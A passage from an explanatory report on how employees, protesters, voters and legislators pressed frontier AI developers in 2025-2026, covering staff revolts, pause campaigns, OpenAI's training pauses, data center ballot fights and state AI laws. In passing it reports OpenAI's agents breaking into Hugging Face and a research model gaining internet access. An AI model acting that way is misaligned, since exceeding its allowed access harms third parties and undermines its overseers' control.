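Pi and colleagues attribute the difference to the contracts. The Nimbus agreement bars Google from withdrawing its services, while Maven was coming up for renewal and Google could let it lapse. Signing such a clause makes it much harder for a company to give in later, whatever its staff do. Nimbus's opponents would have had to use their leverage before Google signed, but employees often don't hear about a government contract until afterwards.

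Attitudes in the industry had also changed. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites evidence that large AI companies now take on more military work with less resistance from their workers. With only two cases, nobody can tell how much of the difference between them was due to the contract and how much to a weaker staff movement or a tougher employer.

The victory over Maven was also limited. Employees stopped Google's part in one project for a few years, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and Google was building AI prototypes for the military again by 2025.

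### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

The clearest recent case of staff pressure at a frontier developer concerns personal donations to Leading the Future by Brockman, an executive, and his wife, Anna. The group had said the couple would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They paid the first $25 million, but in June 2026 Brockman told employees on the company's Slack that they had "no plans to donate more at this time".

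Many OpenAI employees saw the super PAC as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. The headline of Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes the retreat by Brockman, the company's president, to these employees. Brockman wrote that he felt "terrible" about how the group kept reflecting on OpenAI and distracting people there, which at least partly supports that reading.

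Brockman also seems to have had his own doubts. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the super PAC expected the second payment in the first three months of 2026, but it never came. In a May interview, before he sent the message, Brockman said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Employees were complaining during the same months, though, so staff pressure may have been one source of his doubts.

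Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, emphasizes a wider public backlash against AI and data centers, and says links to the super PAC had become "almost poisonous" to candidates. QuitGPT was also attacking Brockman's donations.

In July OpenAI employees said they would give more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. In August *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reported that the workers had aligned themselves politically with their company's main competitor. In September about 100 Democratic campaign staffers asked their party's leaders to refuse the group's money. All of this happened after the June message, so it can't have caused the decision, though it may have discouraged Brockman from changing his mind. The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside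 and outside OpenAI, but it has an interest in saying so.

Staff criticism probably contributed to a decision that Brockman was already inclined to make. The effect on Leading the Future was modest, because the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had given it $50 million. Brockman never announced his decision, and the public learned of it on September 30, when the *New York Times* published the leaked message, more than three months after OpenAI's staff had read it.

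### Why researchers have leverage

A frontier developer can replace a lost subscriber with a little advertising, but a leading researcher is hard to replace because few people can do the work and rivals want to hire all of them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that offers someone $200 million presumably expects that person to be worth at least as much. By that measure, one departure could hurt OpenAI more than losing a year's revenue from everyone who signed QuitGPT's pledge. Only a handful of people earn this much, and companies spread the money over several years, but the gap is still very large.

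The researchers' threat to leave is also believable because they can find work elsewhere. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, when the board fired Altman and Microsoft offered him a job. By the following Monday, more than 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him there. More than 730 eventually signed, nearly the whole company, according to Allwork.Space (2023). Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, a change of leadership that no petition or boycott has ever achieved at a frontier developer.

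Researchers may also have shifted company policy. OpenAI employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from opposing AI regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill that would require independent audits. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives have to embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

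An OpenAI spokesperson instead said that the company's positions depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that is advancing. Curi's sources add that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. All three pressures grew during 2026, so it's hard to separate their effects. The best evidence for the employees' version would be an internal record of executives changing a position after staff objected and before anything changed outside the company. The Slack messages about Brockman come closest to that.

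This leverage works only when many people use it together. On October 1, the day after the news about Brockman, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI can keep running without three employees, though it would collapse if 700 left. The three published a letter, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Staff leverage could also fade if AI systems take over more of the research, since the staff would no longer be so scarce.

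### Why the staff aren't the public

Employees meet some of the requirements for oversight much more easily than outsiders do. They can see what the company is building, understand it, and put pressure on the company. But they act for their own reasons, which may not match what other people want.

The plainest example is the 2023 revolt in which OpenAI's staff defeated the directors who had fired Sam Altman. Those directors ran a nonprofit that was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. OpenAI was also about to close a deal that would have let employees sell part of their stake in its future profits, and Fortune (2023) noted that Altman's firing could cost them a very large payout. Many of them surely also admired Altman and distrusted the board's reasons, which it had barely explained. Whatever their motives, their revolt was the most powerful collective action in the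 industry's history, and it weakened the board that was meant to oversee the company.

In 2026 researchers used the same leverage to ask for more safety and more regulation, which polls suggest many Americans also want. But nobody outside the companies chose these researchers. Reis, who hopes AI workers will resist harmful uses of their work, calls them a relatively privileged group. People who lose jobs to AI or live beside a data center have different concerns, and can't vote a researcher out for ignoring those concerns. Officials in Washington complained to Curi that companies kept changing position on regulation, and one source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. That source may just have wanted a more compliant company. Still, an elected government has some reason to object if a deal it negotiates also needs the approval of a few hundred highly paid scientists.

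Confidentiality is a further limit, because employees who can act on what they know may not be free to tell anyone else. Two of the three researchers whom OpenAI fired had worked on the investigation into its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and one was the technical contact for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, deny being the source of a leak to the press and say that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in that account, and OpenAI says they broke the trust on which its security depends. But if they are right about their colleagues, outside experts will find it harder to learn what worries the company's staff.

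## Campaigns to pause or freeze AI

Most people who worry about AI don't work at OpenAI, so they can't put pressure on it by threatening to resign. Since 2023, several groups have tried to give them another way to press for a halt, or at least a delay, in the training of more powerful models. Most Americans share these groups' concern about the pace of AI, but very few people attend their protests.

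### A large majority and small crowds

In late September 2026, the polling center AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent said it was too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

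The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so 64 percent is about 170 million people. Turnout at the year's protests, in the US and Britain, was tiny by comparison:

- February 28, London: more than 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to a press release from PauseAI (2026), which helped organize the march.
- March 21, San Francisco: "dozens" gathered outside Anthropic, as Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported for a local television station.
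- July 11, San Francisco: the crowd numbered in the "low hundreds", by the estimate of a novelist who joined it (Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).
- September 17, San Francisco: about two dozen people rallied outside a technology conference (Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).
- October 20, San Francisco: about two dozen stood outside OpenAI during a walkout across 50 cities and campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).
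- November 21, London: about 1,000 marched to Downing Street with PauseAI UK, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.
- December 5, London: "hundreds" took the same route, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

The San Francisco counts are the most reliable because most come from local reporters. For the February march in London, a volunteer claimed "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026). PauseAI's lower figure, which *One year of PauseAI UK* later repeated as "around 300", is easier to believe because organizers would rather report a large crowd than a small one.

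The two latest London figures are less reliable. CiudadCCS, a Caracas newspaper, doesn't say who counted the 1,000 people in November, and the number may have come from PauseAI. The December figure comes from a single small trade site. In its invitation to the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug asked for regulation and more democratic oversight, not a pause.

The October walkout would have drawn about 1,200 people nationwide if every rally had been as large as the one outside OpenAI. That is one participant for every 140,000 Americans who think AI is moving too fast. Only the November march in London reached the thousand participants needed for a campaign to be included in Chenoweth's datasets. The No Kings demonstrations showed that Americans still protest.

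The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want help for laid-off workers or a slower rollout in schools rather than a freeze. The smallest protests were also on weekdays, when protesters had to miss work or class, while most of the larger ones were on Saturdays.

Most of the people who joined PauseAI UK's campaign online in September did not join the November march. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Within days, tens of thousands of people had joined the campaign, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Even if only 20,000 joined, the march was a twentieth of that size, and some of the marchers had surely supported the group before September.

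PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes blame a lack of organization. Their paper, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, cites the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied to take part believed in the cause. The main differences between those who went and those who withdrew were whether they knew other participants and had organized before. If the same is true of AI, more frightening headlines will lead people to sign up as supporters, but they will join a march when someone they know asks them to.

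### Letters, lobbying and conditional promises

The campaigns differ in what they demand and in what they could use to get it:

| Campaign | Demand | Possible leverage | Response by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | The signers' standing as experts | No developer paused |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public supports it | Experts' standing and voters' support | Bills and speeches, but no ban |
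| PauseAI, since 2023 | A global pause under a binding treaty | Votes, and a few suppliers of AI chips | Meetings and sympathetic politicians, but no treaty |
| Stop the AI Race, 2026 | Each chief executive promises to pause if every other major developer credibly does | The executives' own warnings, and their reputations | Similar promises with more conditions |
| National walkout, October 2026 | Congress freezes AI development | Votes, two weeks before the midterm elections | No freeze |
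| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Stop treating Anthropic as a safe AI company | Its reputation before a share sale | No reported change of policy |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized the first two. The 2023 letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't pause quickly, but it gave companies no assurance that their rivals would stop too. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI developer, xAI, a few months later.

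PauseAI began in 2023 as a Discord server and now has groups in more than 15 countries. It spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. Its volunteers in Germany have briefed more than 40 members of parliament, and PauseAI France has over a hundred paying members. After the group held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the EU's code of practice to restrict development beyond certain capability levels. Adopting this would be a major change in EU policy, but so far it is one legislator's suggestion.

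PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also proposes a shortcut through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to pause. The plan has a gap in China, which is building its own chip industry. PauseAI also has no power over the three companies, so it would have to persuade them or the governments that regulate them.

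Other groups have pressed AI company executives to support a pause. PauseAI was asking companies to support one "in principle" in October 2023, according to *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. By early 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause. In its invitation to the February march, PauseAI described this as "one down, two to go", with Anthropic and OpenAI remaining.

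That summer, Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, said it expected the company would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same and if systems existed to catch cheating. Sloan pointed out that this closely matched what he had marched for. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

These promises are easy to make, because nobody has to act on them until everyone else does. Suppose five developers would have to take part, and each has an 80 percent chance of keeping its word. The chance that all five do is about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power), and if one refuses, the other four are released from their promises. Legislators can still quote the promises when a company claims that a pause is unthinkable. But a company can also take a promise back. The organizers of the November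 statement complained that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

Crowds are good at saying a plain "no", so a pause is easy for them to demand, but enforcing it requires oversight. A defeated tax bill can return only if a legislator introduces another one in public, whereas a company could restart a training run overnight without any outsider noticing. That is why da Rui and Fournes want a treaty with inspections and a permanent body to enforce it.

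Politicians have begun to respond, mostly in words. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, but President Trump opposes slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. In Britain, more than 70 parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for international safeguards that month (IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026)). On December 1, ten days after the march to Downing Street, Burnham urged world leaders to agree on safeguards (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026)). The march may have helped persuade him, but Coxon's warning and a summer of AI break-ins were stronger reasons to act.

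### What made OpenAI pause

OpenAI stopped or slowed work on its models several times in 2026. Incidents at the company explain these pauses better than the protests do.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company let some staff use a model it had trained to work on long tasks, then suspended access after seeing kinds of failure that its usual tests had missed. By August 10, OpenAI had also halted some internal work on a new model because of the cyber threat the model might pose, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

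The best-known pause followed eight days later, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week stop to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. According to the technology site tbreak's summary of the announcement, OpenAI paused because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that the coming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" level of cyber capability.

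OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

In each case OpenAI stopped work connected with a specific danger it had found. It used the August pause to strengthen its test environments and monitoring. Under the new rules, staff should get an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and must stop the run if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If OpenAI had mainly wanted to satisfy the marchers, it could have promised to stop if its rivals did, as they were asking. The July march that began at its office had drawn a few hundred people at most.

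Outside pressure may still have affected how long OpenAI paused and how openly it discussed the pause. Another company had been the victim of the break-in, and members of Congress were pushing an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also mentions a voluntary federal review, and quotes the head of a safety nonprofit who thought OpenAI also had to consider its own researchers' reaction. The July suspension is the clearest evidence that incidents alone could be enough to prompt a pause, because the failures occurred in limited internal use and few outsiders could have known about them.

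The pauses weaken the claim that a leading developer can't stop without falling behind. OpenAI stopped important training for two weeks and remained a leading developer. But OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended, and the public could only read about these decisions.

### PauseAI's answers to its critics

Some people who share PauseAI's fears doubt that public opinion has much effect on decisions about pausing AI. Da Rui and Fournes reply that politicians often agree in private but have no reason to act. At the Brussels conference, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group that she shared its position but needed more public support. Fournes, who runs PauseAI and used to work in finance, compares such politicians to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money along with everyone else but are ruined if they lose it alone.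 A visible movement would make it safer for a politician to support a pause before others do.

The argument is plausible, but one conversation is weak evidence for it, and asking for more public support is also a polite way to say no. The Belgian experiments provide some further evidence, since larger and more united crowds made politicians slightly more willing to act.

Da Rui and Fournes write that messages from constituents carry weight because people have taken time to find out whom to write to and what to say. But Activoice, a PauseAI tool they go on to describe, removes most of that effort by letting people send a personalized email in under a minute. It has helped produce thousands of emails across 14 countries. Legislators will probably discount these emails once they learn how the tool works, as Tufekci expected Congress to do with easy phone calls.

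A mass movement may also drift from its purpose or come under the control of one political party. PauseAI has tried to prevent this by requiring local groups, which run their own activities, to accept a common charter. The central organization can withdraw their right to use the name. PauseAI also avoids party politics and refuses to work with groups that it expects to encourage violence. Fournes and da Rui distance themselves from general hostility to AI, though their latest campaign uses fear of losing jobs to start conversations about extinction.

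These rules bind only PauseAI's chapters. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions, organized the October walkout. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement among its partners, and a sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Labow found that Democrats and Republicans care to a similar degree about keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, but differ much more over the environment. If voters come to see a freeze as a climate cause, it could therefore lose the support of many Republicans who now think AI is moving too fast.

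So far the protests are probably too small to polarize many people. Marches are also unlikely to win many people over, since most of the much larger movements that Gethin and Pons studied had almost no effect on opinion.

### Are the protests manufactured?

Some critics think the movement is fake, including Eastman (2026), who makes the charge on a conservative blog in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. Others suspect that AI companies' warnings are marketing, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

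The protests are planned, but paid organizers and good props don't make a movement fake. PauseAI has paid staff, Irreplaceable has professional organizers behind it, and even Sloan wondered who had paid for the marching band in July. Bayard Rustin's staff also spent months preparing the March on Washington. A protest would be manufactured if its participants didn't hold the views on their signs, or if its backers had invented the public concern.

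The available evidence suggests otherwise. Most respondents to AP-NORC's poll were worried, and they came from a random panel that no campaign controls. Over three years, PauseAI spent about an eightieth of what Andreessen Horowitz alone gave to the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future. Eastman herself describes the marchers as a "small but vocal contingent", which would be a small turnout for a lavishly funded campaign. Some of them have also made considerable sacrifices. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, who put her astrophysics degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI and helped organize an emergency protest after Coxon resigned.

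The marketing charge is harder to dismiss entirely, because companies may well benefit from seeming powerful. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, calls the suspicion understandable but answers that many leading scientists share the fear. Coxon also left his job over it, which suggests he wasn't trying to promote his employer. The movement does depend heavily on insiders, whose warnings are its most persuasive material. Irreplaceable's page for the walkout quotes warnings from employees and chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and PauseAI UK's surge in September followed Coxon's resignation.

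### The nuclear freeze

Irreplaceable and other campaigners model their efforts on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had opposed particular weapons, which drew the public into technical arguments. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) credits Forsberg's success to a demand that was simple, ambitious and binding on both sides.

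That year, before holding any mass marches, activists put a nuclear freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. They won 59 percent of the vote, even though Ronald Reagan carried those districts. Similar measures then passed almost everywhere they appeared, in votes covering about a third of the American electorate. The coalition included unions, retired admirals and Hollywood celebrities, but the historian Henry Maar considers religious groups its most important backers, above all the Catholic bishops. On June 12, 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York.

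Irreplaceable claims that after the march "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", but this did not happen immediately. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution, the Senate rejected the idea, and the United States began placing new missiles in Western Europe. Reagan won a landslide the next year. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, which went further than a freeze but covered fewer weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives antinuclear campaigners much of the credit for pushing governments toward talks. Others give more credit to Gorbachev, or to Reagan's own horror of nuclear war.

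Stop the AI Race has copied the best feature of Forsberg's plan, since its promise also binds a developer only if the others stop. In other ways, AI is harder to freeze than nuclear weapons. Two governments owned nearly all the weapons in 1982, and American voters could remove one of them. Several companies in at least two countries now train frontier models, so voters must first get their government to control the companies and then get it to reach a deal with its rivals. Satellites could photograph missile silos and seismometers could detect underground tests, but a forbidden training run may look from outside like any other work in a data center. Under an AI freeze, customers, investors and employers would also have to give up better products they expect soon, whereas few people had any personal use for nuclear weapons.

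The AI campaigns have also taken the steps in a different order. Forsberg's supporters had won local votes and the backing of congregations before the million marched, while PauseAI and Stop the AI Race have relied much more on marches, petitions and meetings with politicians. The closest parallel to the Massachusetts ballot is the wave of local votes on data centers in November 2026. Those votes can block a new data center in a town, but they don't limit what companies train in existing ones.

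## Votes, building permits and laws

The nuclear freeze measures that Massachusetts voters approved in 1980 were advisory. Most of the data center measures on local ballots in November 2026 had legal force, so a town that voted no could block a data center. People who act through a ballot measure, a town council or a state legislature don't have to convince a company that they might hurt it later, because the company needs their permission or has to obey the law they get passed.

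### The votes of November 3

CNBC counted 41 local measures on data center construction in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters went against data centers in 40 of them, Bonatesta reported for the election site Ballotpedia in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed development and defeated 13 that favored it. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

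The winning measures varied widely in strength. Five banned data centers outright, 12 banned most data centers or only large ones, and three in Maine imposed six-month pauses. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters refused to rezone four pieces of residential land for industry. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding, including all seven in Illinois. Trapnell (2026) found in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio alone had 21 measures.

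A score of 40 to 1 probably exaggerates how unpopular data centers are nationally, because towns are more likely to hold a vote if opponents have already organized. But local voters had also voted against data centers on all six measures earlier in the year.

### How much construction opponents have stopped

Three organizations track stopped data center projects, but they count different things. Data Center Watch, a research group that sells reports on the political risks of data centers, includes delays in *Q1 2026*. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the group's second-quarter figures. Relae, a climate company, counts projects that communities stopped, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Heatmap News, an energy publication, counts projects that developers canceled after sustained local opposition in *Data Center Cancellations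 Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

| Source | Period in 2026 | Projects | Planned investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter | 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Relae | Third quarter | 16 stopped | $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | Third quarter | Canceled, number not given | $130 billion |
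| Heatmap News | First three quarters | Canceled, number not given | $260 billion |

Heatmap's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's. Some projects in Heatmap's count may have failed mainly because the developer couldn't get electricity or money, with opposition only adding to the developer's problems. But Heatmap considers its figures an undercount, since only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned cost.

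The $260 billion isn't comparable to the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centers and AI in 2026. Spending on a canceled campus would have been spread over several years, and some of these proposals would never have reached construction anyway.

The increase in data center cancellations is clearer than their total number. Relae counted 16 cancelled projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025 (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments stopped 11 of the 16, formally denying seven and banning four through zoning. Developers withdrew the other five.

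### From a Facebook group to a council vote in Peculiar

Peculiar, Missouri, is a town of about 6,000 people near Kansas City. In 2023 a large technology company, which nobody identified to residents, approached the town's leaders about a data center, according to *Peculiar Data Center* (Lewis, 2026), a University of Michigan case study. Mayor Doug Stark announced the plan in January 2024. The developer, Diode Ventures, proposed to spend $1.5 billion on a 504-acre site with up to seven buildings, DatacenterDynamics reported. The city changed its zoning code to allow data centers in light industrial areas.

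Chad Buck, a housebuilder who lives nearby, started a Facebook group against the project. It grew to nearly 1,000 people, equal to a sixth of the town, according to Ledonne in *Peculiar reverses zoning for data center after cries from neighbors*. The mayor said many opponents lived outside the city limits, so probably less than a sixth of Peculiar's voters had joined.

The group's posts may have mattered more than its size. Buck and some neighbors traveled to Nebraska to see Google's and Meta's data centers, and he shared pictures of the power lines and substations. A woman fighting a Google project in Indiana had driven to Ohio to record videos of other data centers. Wendy Reigel, a former math teacher who had just helped defeat a data center in Chesterton, Indiana, mailed her 200 leftover yard signs to Peculiar. One resident told The Washington Post, in a report the Press Herald carried,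 that she had supported the project because it might pay for a better police station, but the Facebook group helped change her mind.

On August 15 the city administrator confirmed that he and the mayor had signed nondisclosure agreements with Diode. In September the planning commission proposed taking data centers back out of the zoning code. The Board of Aldermen, the town's elected council, voted unanimously to do so on October 21 in front of a packed room. One alderman said city staff had misled the board by comparing data centers to factories for computer equipment.

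This was a digitally coordinated public in most respects. It formed quickly around a Facebook page, and some of its members had never taken part in local politics before. But its members could also fill the council chamber, and the aldermen had the legal power to give them what they wanted. But Stark said the project could have brought the city, its schools and its fire district hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the public fight had damaged the town's reputation with other developers.

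### Why a town can stop what a petition can't

Opponents of a data center have several advantages over people who object to an AI model:

- The site is fixed. A developer can release a model everywhere at once, but it has to put a building on a particular piece of land with enough power and water.
- The developer needs local permission. A council can refuse to rezone the land, and a utility can refuse to serve it. In April 2026 the water authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, stopped new service to data centers for a year. According to Fortune (2026), that blocked one planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory.
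- Neighbors can see and hear the costs. They can visit a working data center and listen to the cooling system, without needing an expert to interpret a safety report.
- Officials have to decide on a known date, so organizers know when to bring people and whom to persuade.

Developers can take away the last advantage by keeping their plans secret. Reigel told the Post that residents often learn of a project days before the hearing, after officials have signed nondisclosure agreements and sometimes after the land has changed hands.

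The timing of local restrictions seems to matter a great deal. In *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, Miklian (2026) matched 2,191 projects with 603 local restrictions, 534 of them adopted in 2026. Counties were most likely to adopt their first restriction within six months of a project's announcement, and restrictions adopted then were the most likely to prevent construction. Later, the developer has spent money on the site and may hold permits that give it legal rights. In places without local news, many residents didn't hear about projects in time.

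Miklian also explains why a developer's usual threat to build somewhere else has become much less effective. It works on officials who want the tax revenue, but residents who expect noise and few jobs would be glad to see the developer go.

Miklian expected early restrictions to make the most difference where residents had organized first, but the largest gap in construction was in counties with no recorded opposition, which weakens the case for crediting the protesters. Officials may have acted on their own there, or residents may have complained without newspaper coverage. Counties that act early may also face weaker projects, so the comparison can't show how much construction the restrictions prevented.

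The council in Festus, Missouri, approved a data center by 6 votes to 2. Days later, four of the members who had voted for it lost their seats in an election where turnout more than doubled. The election came too late to prevent the approval, which remained. The project was still going ahead in April 2026, according to KCUR's *Missouri residents opposed a data center. Their effort became national news* (2026). Opponents had to sue, claiming that the old council had broken the open meetings law.

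Such lawsuits can succeed. In December 2023 Prince William County, Virginia, rezoned land beside a Civil War battlefield for the Digital Gateway, a 22-million-square-foot data center complex. The state's Court of Appeals voided the rezonings in a case about whether the county had properly notified the public. QTS, one of the two developers, ended the project in July 2026 (All Virginia News, *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future*, 2026). By then the dispute had lasted more than five years.

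### Do blocked projects move elsewhere?

"Developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate," says Daniel Aldrich, who studies where societies put unpopular facilities, in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*. Diode had other campuses under way around Kansas City when Peculiar turned it down. Provident, the developer that withdrew from Chesterton, also had a proposal in nearby Burns Harbor, but withdrew it after Reigel campaigned there too.

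A developer can also plan for refusals. Heatmap found that about half of the data center projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled. A company that needs five data centers and expects to lose half of its applications can file ten. It pays for more land options and loses time, but it may still get the five it needs.

Moving is becoming harder, however. Miklian found that after one county adopted a restriction, its neighbors were more likely to do the same. Some governments now act before anyone has proposed a project, and New York has paused new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, across the state (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. A state can also prevent local restrictions by taking the decision away from its towns.

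Nobody seems to have followed many canceled projects to see where their developers went next. If the developers mostly move to counties with no local newspaper, the towns that stopped the projects have passed the problem to people less able to object. If developers build less in total, the opposition is slowing the growth of AI.

Even then it would be a crude way to control AI. A council can ask how loud the generators will be, but it can't find out what a company will train on the machines, and a delay affects hospital software as much as a dangerous model. Most opponents aren't trying to supervise AI anyway. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) sorted Reddit posts against data centers by theme. About 43 percent were mainly about water and electricity, 34 percent about secrecy and contested local approvals, and only 13 percent about wider political opposition, such as Bernie Sanders's call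 for a national pause on construction.

Most of the council's power also ends when it grants the permit. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, tried to keep some of that power with a measure that requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or need more than half a million gallons of water a day. The measure also sets community standards that can be enforced after construction.

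### Who defeated the federal moratorium

Only legislators can require an AI developer to explain what it does inside its buildings. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied a version of the ban to federal money for broadband. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

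Most of the opposition to the moratorium came from officeholders and established organizations. Forty attorneys general from both parties, 260 state legislators and, a few days before the vote, 17 Republican governors signed letters of protest. More than 140 advocacy groups wrote to Congress. Child safety campaigners and unions lobbied against the moratorium, and on the right, Steve Bannon attacked it on his show.

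Senator Marsha Blackburn's change of position was crucial. Her state, Tennessee, had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the provision with Cruz but abandoned it a day later, when child safety groups and others objected. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in moving to strike the whole provision.

The margin makes the victory look easier than it was, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once his deal had collapsed. The opponents also had the simpler task of blocking a proposal, so governors who disliked AI regulation could oppose it alongside campaigners who wanted much more regulation.

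### What three state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three target the largest frontier developers, which in California and New York means those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The details of the New York and Illinois laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

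| Test of oversight | What the laws provide | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to information | Published safety frameworks, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | The developer writes the framework, and must first notice the incident |
| Ability to judge | Annual independent audits in Illinois, starting in 2028 | California and New York don't require them |
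| Power to impose a cost | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation in New York | The largest developers can easily afford them |
| Persistence | Duties that continue from one model to the next | A later legislature or Congress can remove them |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But a company can keep that duty light by promising little, and it can revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

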